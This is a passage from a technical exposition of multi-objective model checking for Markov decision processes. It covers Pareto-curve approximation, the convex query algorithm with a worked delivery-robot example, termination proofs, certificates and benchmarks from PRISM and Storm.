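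With weights (1/2, 1/2), the first round again finds B, which breaks the incident limit, so the bound does not change. The weights (0.9, 0.1) then separate r from B and lead to C. A mixture of B and C can keep to 0.5 incidents with a delay of 2.5 minutes, so the bound becomes 2.5 and r becomes (−0.5, −2.5). This point lies on the edge between B and C. Its weighted sum with weights (3/4, 1/4) is −1, and no policy has a larger sum with those weights, so the algorithm stops and returns 2.5 minutes.

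The weight of the open objective must be positive. Otherwise, a round could end in a tie that gives no information about this objective. With weights (1, 0), for example, the weighted sum ignores delay, so even the best sum would not show whether a faster policy exists. If no policy meets the other bounds, some round gives a weighted sum below w·r, as in an achievability query, and the algorithm reports that there is no solution.

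Stopping early still gives bounds on the answer. In the example, the half-space from the first round is x + y ≥ 2, which rules out any delay below 1.5 minutes at 0.5 incidents. After the second round, the designer knows that the answer is between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes and has a policy that attains 2.5 minutes.

### Approximating the Pareto curve

A Pareto query has no requirement r to guide the search, so Forejt and colleagues look for the largest gap between an inner and an outer approximation of the region. The inner approximation consists of the mixtures of the value vectors found so far, and the outer approximation is the intersection of the half-spaces. The Pareto curve always lies between the two.

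Their algorithm for two objectives first optimises each objective alone. For the robot, in the original units, this gives C with the half-space x ≥ 0 and A with the half-space y ≥ 0. Their boundaries meet at (0, 0), a perfect result that the outer approximation does not yet rule out. The inner approximation reaches only as far as the line from A to C. The algorithm then chooses the weights (1/2, 1/2), for which (0, 0) lies furthest beyond this line. With these weights, the weighted-sum step gives B and the half-space x + y ≥ 2.

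Two smaller gaps remain. The point (2, 0) lies beyond the edge from A to B, and (0, 2) lies beyond the edge from B to C, both at a distance of about 0.63. Optimizing with the weights (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) tests these edges. It finds no better policy, but it gives the half-spaces x + 3y ≥ 4 and 3x + y ≥ 4. After five weighted-sum steps, the inner and outer approximations have the same edges, and the Pareto curve is exact.

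In general, each step finds a new corner or confirms that an edge belongs to the curve. If every step returns a corner, a curve with N corners takes 2N − 1 steps. A designer who needs less precision can stop once no gap is wider than some tolerance. This tolerance is a distance in the space of value vectors, so it depends on the units. For example, measuring the robot's delay in seconds would make the same gaps look much wider.

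### Why the search ends

The achievability algorithm terminates because of the geometry of the achievable region. Suppose a round does not end with "no", so w·q ≥ w·r. By the choice of weights, w·x < w·r for every point x already in X, so every earlier point has a smaller weighted sum than q.

The points of the region with the largest weighted sum form a face. The new point q is on this face and no earlier point is, so each round finds a new face. A polytope has finitely many faces, so the algorithm must stop. The same argument applies to numerical queries, where a tie between w·q and w·r can also end the search. The argument requires the weighted-sum step to be exact, but value iteration only approximates the totals.

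Counting policies also gives an upper bound on the number of points the algorithm can collect. Every q is the value vector of a deterministic policy and differs from all the previous ones. If there are no time limits, the bound is the number of deterministic memoryless policies, which is mⁿ for an MDP with n states and m actions in each. For 100 states and two actions, this is already about 10³⁰.

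### Curves with very many corners

Even with only two objectives, the Pareto curve of an MDP with n states can have n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. Etessami and colleagues construct such MDPs in their Theorem 2.1, with two reachability probabilities as the objectives.

The construction starts from a shortest-path problem in which each edge of a network has two costs, for example money and time. The nodes lie in layers, and every edge leads to the next layer, so every path from the start to the goal has exactly k edges. Earlier work showed that the curve of best trade-offs between the two total costs can have superpolynomially many corners in such networks.

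Etessami and colleagues turn each node into a state and each edge into an action. They also add two absorbing target states, red and blue. An edge from layer i with costs c and d becomes an action that leads

- to red with probability 2ⁱ(2h − c)/(8h·2ᵏ),
- to blue with probability 2ⁱ(2h − d)/(8h·2ᵏ),
- to the edge's end node with probability 1/2,
- to the goal with the remaining probability,

where h is the largest cost of any edge. Cheap edges give a better chance of reaching the targets. Since the run follows each edge with probability 1/2, it reaches layer i along the chosen path with probability 1/2ⁱ. The factor 2ⁱ cancels this, so a cost counts equally wherever it occurs on the path.

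Adding up the contributions of all k edges, the probability of reaching red is

(2hk − total cost)/(8h·2ᵏ).

The formula for blue is the same but uses the second cost. As an example for red, take a path of two edges whose first costs are 1 and 4, and let h = 4. The first edge leads to red with probability 7/128. The run reaches the second edge with probability 1/2, and that edge leads to red with probability 8/128, so it adds 4/128. The total is 11/128, which matches the formula for a cost of 5.

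A deterministic policy therefore corresponds to a path. Maximising any weighted sum of the two probabilities is the same as minimising the corresponding weighted sum of costs, and the corners of the two Pareto curves match one to one.

No algorithm can list so many corners in polynomial time. An achievability query can often be decided from a few corners near the required point, so the theorem doesn't prove that Forejt and colleagues' search is slow on such queries. It does mean that counting corners cannot give a polynomial bound on the search's rounds. If the search used the ellipsoid method to choose the weights instead, the general theory of convex optimisation guarantees that polynomially many weighted-sum steps would be enough.

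### Small approximate curves

An approximate curve can be small even when the exact one is huge. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 2000 that any linear program with several objectives has an approximate curve, accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε, with only polynomially many points. Etessami and colleagues apply this result to the flow program to get their polynomial-time approximation.

Few points are needed to approximate the curve. Suppose we want to maximise two probabilities, and the first lies between one in a million and 1. We can divide this range into about 1,390 strips, each with an upper end 1 per cent above its lower end. In each strip, we keep the achievable point with the largest second probability. Any other point in the strip is no better in the second probability and at most 1 per cent better in the first. So about 1,390 points approximate the curve to within 1 per cent,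 no matter how many corners it has. With more objectives, the strips become boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

The two-objective search of Forejt and colleagues also converges to the curve quickly. Each gap between the inner and outer approximations is a triangle whose base joins two neighbouring points already found. The next weighted-sum step draws a line parallel to this base that touches the region at a new point. If the line crosses the triangle at a fraction λ of its height, the two remaining triangles together have λ(1 − λ) times the original area, which is at most a quarter of it.

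For the robot, the first triangle has an area of 8. The step that finds B leaves two triangles with an area of 1 each, together exactly a quarter of the original area. If the algorithm processes every current gap before the smaller ones this creates, ten passes take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 steps and leave less than a millionth of the original area undecided. This bound holds for every convex curve, including those with superpolynomially many corners. But it limits the area in the original units, so a very small probability can still have a large relative error.

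### The 2012 benchmarks

Forejt and colleagues implemented their algorithms in the model checker PRISM and compared them with its earlier linear programming implementation. They used a PC with a 2.66 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. Their models include protocols for reaching agreement between processes (consensus) and for choosing network addresses (Zeroconf), teams of agents that form to complete tasks, and a scheduler that trades completion time against energy. The table gives some results for numerical queries with two objectives.

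| Model | States | Linear programming | Weighted sums | Weighted-sum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 29,572 | 5.25 s | 1.69 s | 3 |
| Scheduler | 31,965 | 59.15 s | 6.10 s | 8 |
| Consensus | 61,017 | 144.06 s | 0.87 s | 3 |
| Consensus | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s | 3 |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s | 2 |
| Scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,938.94 s | 8 |

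The paper reports that weighted sums were up to about 150 times faster than linear programming. The speed-up for the smaller consensus model in the table is 165, but this is an outlier. Across the 16 instances that both methods solved, the smallest speed-up is about 3 and the median is about 16. Weighted sums also handled models more than 20 times larger than the largest one that linear programming solved. The comparison uses a single implementation on 2012 hardware, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about modern solvers.

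The number of steps is more informative because it doesn't depend on the hardware. No numerical query needed more than 8 weighted-sum steps, although the worst case is exponential. Whole Pareto curves for two objectives took between 2 and 11 steps. For the team formation model with 907,993 states, the curve for two objectives took 6 steps and 13 seconds, and adding a third objective raised this to 57 steps and 142 seconds.

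Forejt and colleagues also tested a power management controller with limits of 100, 200 and 300 steps. The linear programming implementation could not produce an answer for any of these limits. The weighted-sum method answered each numerical query in under 5 seconds. PRISM offers both methods.

### Later extensions

The search requires only a convex region and a way to optimise weighted sums over it, so researchers have extended it by replacing the weighted-sum step. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, added objectives such as average energy use per hour over an unlimited run. These are hard to combine with totals, because a total can stay finite only if rewards eventually stop accumulating, while a long-run average is unaffected by any finite part of the run.

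In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, one choice gives a long-run average of 4 and a total of −2, and another gives 3 and 0. The Pareto curve is the segment between these two vectors. They also cover Markov automata, which add continuous random waiting times to MDPs. In their experiments with the model checker Storm, the method was faster than an existing tool that used linear programming for long-run averages, and continuous time barely increased the running time.

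Their version of the search also allows inexact weighted-sum steps. Each step returns a policy and an upper bound on the best weighted sum. The policy's value vector enlarges the inner approximation, and the upper bound gives the half-space for the outer one. The half-space therefore never cuts off an achievable point, even if the policy is slightly worse than the best. If the required point falls between the two approximations because the error margin is too wide, the algorithm can repeat the step with a smaller margin.

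For systems made of several parts, *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) applies the search to each part separately. The objectives are the probabilities of leaving a part by each of its exits, and each entrance has its own region. Combining the inner and outer approximations of the parts gives bounds for the whole system without building its full state space.

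D'Argenio and colleagues have another way to avoid exploring the state space. They draw deterministic policies at random and estimate their value vectors by simulation, using memory that doesn't grow with the model. This yields results for models too large for Storm. But a random sample can always miss a better policy, so in finite time the method gives only an inner approximation, with a stated statistical confidence. It can show that a policy meets the hard bounds, but showing that no policy does requires the half-space that comes from optimising a weighted sum.

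One can also move along the curve from corner to corner. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for long-run average costs, the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. With n states and three actions in each, a corner's neighbours are therefore among 2n policies. They also give a formula for the mixing probability at points on the edge between two corners. In a remote state estimation problem where every corner corresponds to a threshold rule, they obtain the exact curve without solving any MDP. Other models can still have an enormous number of corners.

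Van Wijk reimplemented the most common algorithms for *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2024) and found mistakes in leading model checkers and in the papers that describe the methods. Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk followed with *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). Their tools approximate the region from inside and outside until the approximations converge to sound results, according to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*.

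Optimisation researchers call such methods sandwich algorithms. In *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) place both the 2012 search and the 2026 tools in this family, which they consider limited to two or three objectives. The limit applies mainly to approximating the whole front, as the jump from 6 to 57 steps in the team formation model suggests. An achievability or numerical query needs only the part of the boundary near the required point. For the same model with three objectives, Forejt and colleagues answered a numerical query in 2 steps.

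## The convex query algorithm, step by step

The 2012 search needs a point to test. In an achievability query, the limits define this point, and in a numerical query, the search moves it along one axis. With a convex loss, the best trade-off isn't known in advance, so in every round Su and colleagues set a new provisional goal, the best point that the half-spaces found so far still allow. Their algorithm extends an earlier one in which the goal stays fixed.

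### The nearest achievable point to a fixed target

Robinson and Su (2023), in *Multi-Objective Task Assignment and Multiagent Planning with Hybrid GPU-CPU Acceleration*, assign n tasks to n warehouse robots, and the assignment may be random. The planner limits the expected cost of each robot and sets a minimum probability of success for each task. If no policy meets all these limits, the algorithm returns the achievable point nearest to them, which helps the planner more than only learning that the limits can't be met.

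Each round starts from the point in the inner approximation nearest to the target. The difference between this point and the target in each objective determines the next weights. If the new half-space excludes the target, the algorithm also finds the point in the outer approximation nearest to the target. It stops when the two nearest points are within a tolerance ε of each other.

The delivery robot's target is (0, 3), where the first coordinate x is incidents per 100 missions and the second, y, is minutes of delay. The first round puts all the weight on incidents, so the best route is C. C misses the target only on delay, so the second round puts all the weight on delay and finds A. Among the mixtures of A and C, the point nearest the target is (0.5, 3.5). It misses by 0.5 on both coordinates, so the third round weights them equally and finds B. The nearest point is now (0.3, 3.1), with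 gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, which give the weights (3/4, 1/4). No route does better than B and C at these weights, so the new half-space is 3x + y ≥ 4. The target lies outside it, since 3x + y = 3 there. The nearest point of the outer approximation is also (0.3, 3.1), and the algorithm stops after four weighted-sum steps.

The search uses the model only in the weighted-sum step, which helps with large teams. A single MDP for the whole team must record which robots already have a task, so it grows exponentially with the number of robots. But the tasks are independent and the robots don't affect each other, so a weighted sum of costs and success probabilities splits into one term for each pair of robot and task. Robinson and Su solve n² small MDPs, one per pair, then match robots with tasks using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems. For six robots on a 6 × 6 grid, the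 small MDPs have 152,000 states in total, compared with 24.9 million for the team model. With 100 robots, and therefore 200 objectives, a round took 3.9 seconds on a 24-core processor. Their experiments took between 2 and 16 rounds.

### The seven steps

The convex query replaces the fixed target with a moving one and adds hard bounds, which form a box, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ 0 for the robot. The designer also supplies a loss ℓ and a tolerance ε. Su and colleagues always maximise w·x and keep costs positive, so a negative weight means that less is better. The algorithm runs as follows.

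1. Choose a direction w whose entries have absolute values that add up to 1.
2. Find a policy that maximises w·x, and compute its value vector q. Add q to the inner approximation and the half-space w·x ≤ w·q to the outer one.
3. If the outer approximation and the box have no point in common, return "infeasible".
4. Let v_out be the point with the lowest loss among those that lie in both the outer approximation and the box.
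5. Let v_in be the point of the inner approximation nearest to v_out.
6. If v_in lies in the box and ℓ(v_in) − ℓ(v_out) ≤ ε, return v_in.
7. Take v_out − v_in as the new direction, scaled as in step 1, and return to step 2.

In step 2, the weighted-sum step, Su and colleagues find the best policy by policy iteration, which starts from any policy, computes its totals, and switches to better actions until no switch helps. They then compute the policy's total for each objective by value iteration. These computations don't depend on one another, so their tool, MOPMC, can run them in parallel on a graphics processor.

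Steps 3 to 5 do not involve the MDP, so their size depends only on the number of objectives and rounds. Step 3 is a small linear program, and step 4 is a small convex program. The algorithm can skip step 4 if the previous v_out lies in the new half-space, because the outer approximation only shrinks, so a point that was best before and is still allowed must still be best.

Every achievable point within the hard bounds belongs to the set that step 4 searches. The loss at v_out is therefore a lower bound on the loss of any acceptable policy, and this bound never decreases from round to round. In step 6, v_in is both achievable and within the bounds, so its loss is at least the optimal loss. If the losses at v_in and v_out differ by at most ε, the loss at v_in is within ε of optimal.

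Step 4 assumes that a lowest loss exists. This can fail in early rounds if the box is unbounded. Suppose the loss is the delay, the designer sets no lower bound on it, and the first direction counts only incidents. The only half-space is then x ≥ 0, so the outer approximation contains points with arbitrarily negative delays. Setting a lower bound of zero on the delay prevents this without excluding any policy. A squared distance from a target always has a minimum, so it needs no such bound.

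Step 5 finds v_in, the mixture of known value vectors that is nearest to v_out. In two dimensions, the whole inner approximation lies on or behind the line through v_in at right angles to the direction from v_in to v_out, because any point in front of the line would allow a mixture nearer to v_out. The next weighted-sum step looks for a policy whose value vector is as far in front of the line as possible. If this vector is in front of the line, the inner approximation grows towards v_out. If no policy has a value vector in front of the line, the new half-space cuts off v_out. Both happen when the new value vector lies in front of the line but not as far out as v_out. The next section uses these cases to prove that the search ends.

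### The robot's run

Let the loss be x² + y², the squared distance from zero incidents and zero delay. The hard bound is again 0.5 incidents per 100 missions. The first direction is (−1/2, −1/2), which weights incidents and delay equally.

| Round | Direction (incidents, delay) | Best route | New half-space | v_out | v_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1/2, −1/2) | B | x + y ≥ 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
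| 2 | (−1/2, 1/2) | C | y − x ≤ 4 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| 3 | (−3/4, −1/4) | B or C | 3x + y ≥ 4 | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |

In round 1, the weighted sum is −1 for B and −2 for the other two routes. The half-space x + y ≥ 2 alone would allow a loss of 2 at (1, 1), but the box requires x ≤ 0.5, so the best point is (0.5, 1.5), with a loss of 2.5. The inner approximation contains only B, so v_in = (1, 1).

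B's loss of 2 is below 2.5, so a test that compared only the losses would stop here and return a policy with twice the permitted number of incidents. Step 6 therefore also checks that v_in lies in the box.

The second direction is v_out − v_in = (−0.5, 0.5). It favours few incidents and long delays, and C has the largest weighted sum, at 2. The current v_out, (0.5, 1.5), has a weighted sum of only 0.5, so the new half-space doesn't exclude it and v_out doesn't change. The inner approximation is now the segment from B to C. Its nearest point to v_out is (0.8, 1.6), which still breaks the hard bound. The robot reaches this point by taking B in 80 per cent of missions and C in the rest.

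The difference is now (−0.3, −0.1), which scales to (−3/4, −1/4). With these weights, routes B and C tie with a weighted sum of −1, and A has −3. The old v_out has −0.75, more than any policy can attain, so the new half-space excludes it. With 3x + y ≥ 4 and x ≤ 0.5, the lowest loss is at (0.5, 2.5). This point is also halfway between B and C, so v_in and v_out coincide. The algorithm returns (0.5, 2.5), which has a loss of 6.5.

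The search never visits route A. It has to compute the region only near the answer, where the single inequality 3x + y ≥ 4 proves that nothing better exists.

The best policy was already available after round 2, since the segment from B to C contains (0.5, 2.5). But the lower bound on the loss was still 2.5, so round 3 was needed to prove that 6.5 is optimal. If a designer has to stop a long run early, it is therefore worth minimising the loss over the part of the inner approximation that lies in the box. Step 5 instead finds the point nearest to v_out.

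### From the point to a policy

The algorithm returns a value vector, but the robot needs a policy. Step 5 expresses v_in as a mixture of the value vectors found so far, and each of these belongs to a known policy. Su and colleagues use the mixture weights as probabilities, which in the example are 1/2 for B and 1/2 for C.

The controller has to draw one of the policies at the start and follow it throughout. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state generally gives a different value vector. In the variant where route B is sometimes closed, for example, a memoryless policy had to choose B with probability 5/11 to match a single initial draw that picks the route B policy with probability 0.4. A designer who wants a memoryless policy has to compute it from the expected visit counts.

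### A proof that no policy works

Now suppose the delay must also be at most 2 minutes. The first two rounds are the same as before, because v_out = (0.5, 1.5) satisfies this limit too. Round 3 again adds the half-space 3x + y ≥ 4. Within the box, 3x + y is at most 3 × 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the outer approximation and the box have no point in common, and step 3 returns "infeasible".

The inequality by itself proves that no policy meets both limits. Each limit is easy to meet on its own, since C has no incidents and A has no delay. The weights 3 and 1 show how the two limits conflict and how far the designer would have to relax them. For 3x + y to reach 4, the delay limit must rise to 2.5 minutes, or the incident limit to 2/3 per 100 missions, or both must rise by smaller amounts. In this example any of these changes is enough, because the new corner of the box lies on the edge between B and C.

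In the 2012 search, a single half-space always justifies the answer "no", but the convex query may need several half-spaces that exclude the box only in combination. Suppose the designer asks for a delay of at least 4.5 minutes, sets no limits on incidents, and the search has found y − x ≤ 4 and x + y ≤ 4. Either inequality alone allows a delay of 4.5 minutes, the first with x = 1 and the second with x = −1. Adding them gives 2y ≤ 8, so the delay cannot exceed 4 minutes. By Farkas' lemma, such a combination always exists when a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. Infeasibility can therefore always be proved by one inequality that separates the region from the box.

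This proof is only as reliable as the weighted-sum step that produced it. Model checkers have had bugs, so *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) recommends algorithms that return a certificate, which a separate program can check without trusting the solver. The certificates in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) are vectors that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

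For an infeasible query about costs in a model where every run ends, the certificate can consist of the weights and a number z(s) for each state s, with z = 0 at the end of a run. The checker tests, for every action a in every state s, whether

z(s) ≤ weighted cost of a in s + Σ_t p(t,a,s) · z(t),

where p(t,a,s) is here the probability that a leads from s to t. If all these inequalities hold, following any policy step by step shows that its expected weighted cost is at least z at the start. For the robot, z(start) = 4, and the three weighted costs are 12 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C, so the inequalities hold. The checker then only has to confirm that the limits allow no more than 3.5. This takes one pass through the model, whereas value iteration may need thousands.

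For an infeasible query, Su and colleagues' algorithm returns only "infeasible", but its list of half-spaces supplies the weights. Baier and colleagues discuss how to compute certificates for reachability queries with Forejt and colleagues' algorithm, and their tool, built on the model checker Storm, produces and uses these certificates.

### Choosing the loss

The algorithm finds the best trade-off according to the loss, so a poorly chosen loss gives a poor policy, even though that policy is provably optimal for the loss. The documentation of gxshub's *MOPMC* gives mean squared error and variance as example losses. In its example query, a scheduler has limits of 14 on time and 1.25 on energy. With mean squared error, the tool minimises half the sum of the squares of time and energy within these limits. This is half the robot's loss, x² + y², and the halving doesn't change the answer.

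The squared distance from a soft target, Su and colleagues' own example, penalises beating the target as much as missing it. Suppose the robot's target is 0.5 incidents and 3 minutes. A policy can hit it exactly, with a loss of zero, by taking A, the most dangerous route, in 1/16 of missions, B in 4/16 and C in 11/16. An even mixture of B and C is better, with the same number of incidents and half a minute less delay. The convex query still selects the first policy, because the mixture's delay differs from the target.

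A one-sided squared loss avoids this. For target incidents d₁ and target delay d₂, it is

max(0, x − d₁)² + max(0, y − d₂)².

This loss counts only the amounts by which a policy exceeds the target. It is convex, and squaring removes the kink at the target, so it has the continuous gradient that Su and colleagues require. In the example, both policies now have a loss of zero, so the algorithm may return either. The designer can break the tie by adding a small term to the loss, such as 0.01y, that rewards further improvement. The unique answer within the hard bound is then (0.5, 2.5).

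Robinson and Su's algorithm is one-sided in this way because it measures the distance from the target to the extended region, which includes every point worse than some achievable one. If a policy beats the target on delay, the extended region also contains a point with exactly the target delay, so only the excess on the other objectives counts. With ordinary distance, their problem is therefore a convex query with a one-sided squared loss and no box. The two-sided loss also penalizes beating the target, so it gives the same answer only when that penalty makes no difference, as with the target of no incidents and 3 minutes.

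Any squared distance also depends on the units, so the optimal policy can change with them. With that target, the optimal policy takes B in 30 per cent of missions if the designer counts incidents per 100 missions. If the designer counts them per 1,000 missions, the same excess becomes ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large, so the optimal share of B falls to about 3 per cent. If the designer uses the probability per mission, incidents hardly affect the loss, and the optimal share rises to 33 per cent.

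The designer should therefore first divide each excess by an amount that matters equally for every objective. For example, if one extra incident per 100 missions is as bad as three extra minutes, the designer should divide the excess in minutes by 3. Robinson and Su allow for this with a general norm, which measures the length of a vector v by √(vᵀMv) for a suitable matrix M. A diagonal M gives each objective its own scale. They suggest this for problems like theirs, where some objectives are costs and others are probabilities.

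Variance is suitable only for quantities of the same kind, such as the workloads of several robots. It measures how unequal the totals are, regardless of their size. For the delivery robot, the variance is (x − y)²/4, which is zero for both route B at (1, 1) and the point (2, 2), even though (2, 2) is worse in both quantities.

Some natural measures are not convex. The product of incidents and delay is zero for both A and C, so convexity would require it to be at most zero for their even mixture (2, 2), but it is 4 there. With such a loss, a point can be better than all its neighbours without being the best overall, and step 4 may return that point, which would make the lower bound wrong.

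The bounds would still hold if the loss had kinks. Steps 3, 5 and 7 don't use the loss, and step 6 only compares two of its values. Only the solver in step 4 uses the gradient, and a solver that can handle kinks would work there too.

### Directions with mixed signs

In round 2, the direction (−1/2, 1/2) rewarded the robot for being late. The 2012 search and Robinson and Su's algorithm never use such a direction, because they work with the extended region, where a weighted sum that rewarded bad results would have no maximum. The convex query uses the achievable region itself, because a loss may depend on how far a policy beats a target and a box may have lower bounds. Its directions can therefore have any combination of signs.

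The totals must therefore be finite under every policy, even absurd ones. Suppose the robot can wait at the start indefinitely, and each wait adds a minute of delay. A search that only minimises delay would never choose to wait. But with direction (−1/2, 1/2), waiting forever gives an infinite weighted sum, so step 2 has no solution. The 2012 assumption is weaker because it covers only rewards with a lower bound and policies that meet the query's limits on probabilities. Su and colleagues assume that all totals are finite, and note that standard reachability analysis can verify this.

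The convex query also cannot guarantee that all rewards have the same sign, which the 2012 method requires. Even if every objective is a cost, a direction with mixed signs turns some costs into rewards. In this case, finite totals are not enough to make value iteration safe.

To see why, suppose the robot has three options at the start and the direction is again (−1/2, 1/2). It can wait, this time without adding to the delay. It can take a risky route that adds 2 minutes of delay in the first step and 4 expected incidents per 100 missions in the next. Or it can take a safe route that adds 1 minute of delay. The weighted totals are 0 for waiting forever, 1 − 2 = −1 for the risky route and 0.5 for the safe one, so the safe route is best.

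Value iteration, starting from zero, gives the start a value of 1 in the first round, because that round counts the risky route's delay but not its incidents. In the second round, the risky route's value drops to −1, but waiting keeps the old estimate of 1, so the estimate never changes again. The resulting policy waits forever and has an actual total of 0. The half-space through its value vector excludes the safe route, which is achievable, so the algorithm could return a wrong answer or report that a feasible query is infeasible.

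Policy iteration can fail in a similar way. If only the first two options exist and policy iteration starts with the risky route, the start state has a value of −1. Waiting for one step and then taking the same route also gives −1, so policy iteration does not switch, even though waiting forever would give 0.

Both failures depend on a loop that the robot can stay in forever without collecting anything. If every policy ends its run with probability 1, no policy can postpone a penalty forever, and both methods converge to the correct totals whatever the signs. A designer can often meet this condition by adding a counter that ends each run after a fixed number of steps, though this makes the model larger. If the loss never falls when a cost rises and the box has only upper bounds, the search can instead use the extended region in step 5, as Robinson and Su do, so that no direction gives a cost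 positive weight. For the robot, the second direction would then be (−1, 0) rather than (−1/2, 1/2), and the search would still find C in round 2 and stop after round 3.

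## Why the convex query stops, and after how many rounds

The robot's query ended after three rounds, when the best known mixture, v_in, met the best point not yet ruled out, v_out. Su and colleagues state in Theorem 4.4 that the algorithm always stops, even though both points can move from round to round and the region may have far more corners than a computer could list. It returns "infeasible" exactly when no policy meets the hard bounds, and otherwise it returns a point whose loss is within ε of the best permitted loss. The theorem allows ε = 0, so in exact arithmetic the search finds the true optimum after finitely many rounds.

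### Each round finds a new face or confirms an old one

The proof begins with a property of v_in. Let w be the direction of any round after the first, which is v_out − v_in up to scaling. Then no known mixture has a larger weighted sum than v_in:

w·x ≤ w·v_in for every x in the inner approximation.

If some mixture y had a larger weighted sum, moving from v_in towards y by a small fraction t would change the squared distance to v_out by

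−2t(v_out − v_in)·(y − v_in) + t²‖y − v_in‖².

For small t this is negative, so v_in would not be the nearest mixture to v_out.

The weighted-sum step then returns a value vector q that maximizes w·q over the achievable region. Since v_in is achievable, w·q is at least w·v_in.

Suppose first that w·q is larger. Then q has a larger weighted sum than every earlier point, so it lies on a face not reached before, just as in the search of Forejt and colleagues. This can happen only finitely often.

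If w·q equals w·v_in, no achievable point is better than v_in in direction w, so v_in already lies on the face that w selects. The new half-space passes through v_in and cuts off v_out. In the 2012 search, cutting off the required point would answer the query "no". Here v_out was only a provisional goal, so the algorithm chooses another one and continues.

Both outcomes occur in the robot's run. Round 2 reaches the corner C for the first time. Round 3 only removes the old v_out, because v_in is already on the edge from B to C, which is the face that the direction selects.

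### Why the search cannot return to a face forever

We still need to rule out an endless series of rounds that only confirm faces. There are finitely many faces, so such a series would select one of them infinitely often.

Suppose that rounds i and j, with i before j, select the same face, and that the v_in used in round j lies on it. Then w_i·v_in = w_i·q_i, because w_i has the same weighted sum everywhere on the face. The half-space from round i also applies to the v_out used in round j, so w_i·v_out ≤ w_i·q_i. Subtracting gives

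w_i·(v_out − v_in) ≤ 0.

The direction w_j is a positive multiple of v_out − v_in, so w_i·w_j ≤ 0, which means w_i and w_j are at least 90 degrees apart.

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. Su and colleagues state this bound without a full proof, but it follows by induction. In one dimension there are only two directions. In m dimensions, we pick one direction u and subtract from each of the others its component along u. The inner products between the others stay zero or negative, because we subtract from each a product of two numbers that are both zero or negative. Only the exact opposite of u, if present, becomes zero. The remaining vectors lie in m − 1 dimensions and are still at least 90 degrees apart, so there are at most 2(m − 1) of them. Adding u and its opposite gives at most 2m. The positive and negative directions of the m axes reach this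 limit.

So no face can come back more than 2m times, and the algorithm stops.

The search can find the same face more than once. Suppose the robot has no hard bounds and the loss is the squared distance from an unrealistic target of 9 incidents and no delay. If the first direction is (1/3, −2/3), the search finds route A and the half-space x − 2y ≤ 4, which puts v_out at (8, 2). The next direction, (2/3, 1/3), is perpendicular to the first but selects A again. The second half-space, 2x + y ≤ 8, leaves A as the nearest remaining point to the target, and the search ends.

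The proof of termination does not use the loss, which matters only for whether the answer is right. The proof works for any v_out that satisfies the half-spaces and the hard bounds, even if its loss is not the lowest.

### Why the answer is right

Every point of the inner approximation is achievable, and the outer approximation contains the whole region. The correctness claims follow from these two facts and from termination.

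If the algorithm returns "infeasible", no point of the outer approximation meets the hard bounds, so no achievable point does either. Conversely, if no policy meets the bounds, the algorithm cannot return a point, because it returns only achievable points that meet them. Since the algorithm has to stop, it must return "infeasible".

If the algorithm returns v_in, the best permitted loss lies between ℓ(v_out) and ℓ(v_in), and these differ by at most ε.

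The tolerance ε is in units of the loss, so its practical meaning depends on the loss. If the loss is the squared distance from a target, a point whose loss is within ε of the best lies within √ε of the best point. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows the result to be off by up to 0.1 incidents per 100 missions or 0.1 minutes.

### Counting the rounds

Su and colleagues do not state a limit on the number of rounds, but their proof implies one. If the region has F faces, the search needs at most one round to first reach each face and at most 2m more to confirm it, so it takes at most F(1 + 2m) rounds.

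The robot's triangle has seven faces: three corners, three edges and the triangle itself. With two objectives, the limit is 7 × 5 = 35 rounds, while the run took 3. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the standard term "proper faces" for faces of lower dimension than the polytope. A nonzero direction can select only the triangle's six proper faces, which lowers the limit to 6 × 5 = 30.

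The bound can be lowered much further. The inequality w_i·w_j ≤ 0 requires only the later v_in to lie on the face, so it also holds when round i is the first to reach that face. All rounds that select the same face therefore have directions at least 90 degrees apart, so there are at most 2m of them. In the triangle, only one direction selects a given edge, so each edge can be selected at most once. The directions that select a given corner span less than 180 degrees, so at most two of them can be at least 90 degrees apart. The search therefore takes at most 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9 rounds, whatever the loss and the hard bounds.

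Etessami and colleagues showed that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so none of these limits is useful for large models. The theorem guarantees that the search ends but gives no polynomial bound on how long it takes.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the weighted-sum step is exact. If the solver only guarantees a policy within η of the best weighted sum, the half-space w·x ≤ w·q may cut off the best permitted point. The wider half-space w·x ≤ w·q + η is safe, but it may not cut off v_out. In the robot's third round, the best weighted sum is −1 and the weighted sum at v_out is −0.75. If η is at least 0.25, v_out does not move, the step returns a known route, and the next round repeats the same direction. The search then never ends unless the solver reduces η, as Quatmann and Katoen's version of the 2012 search can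 do.

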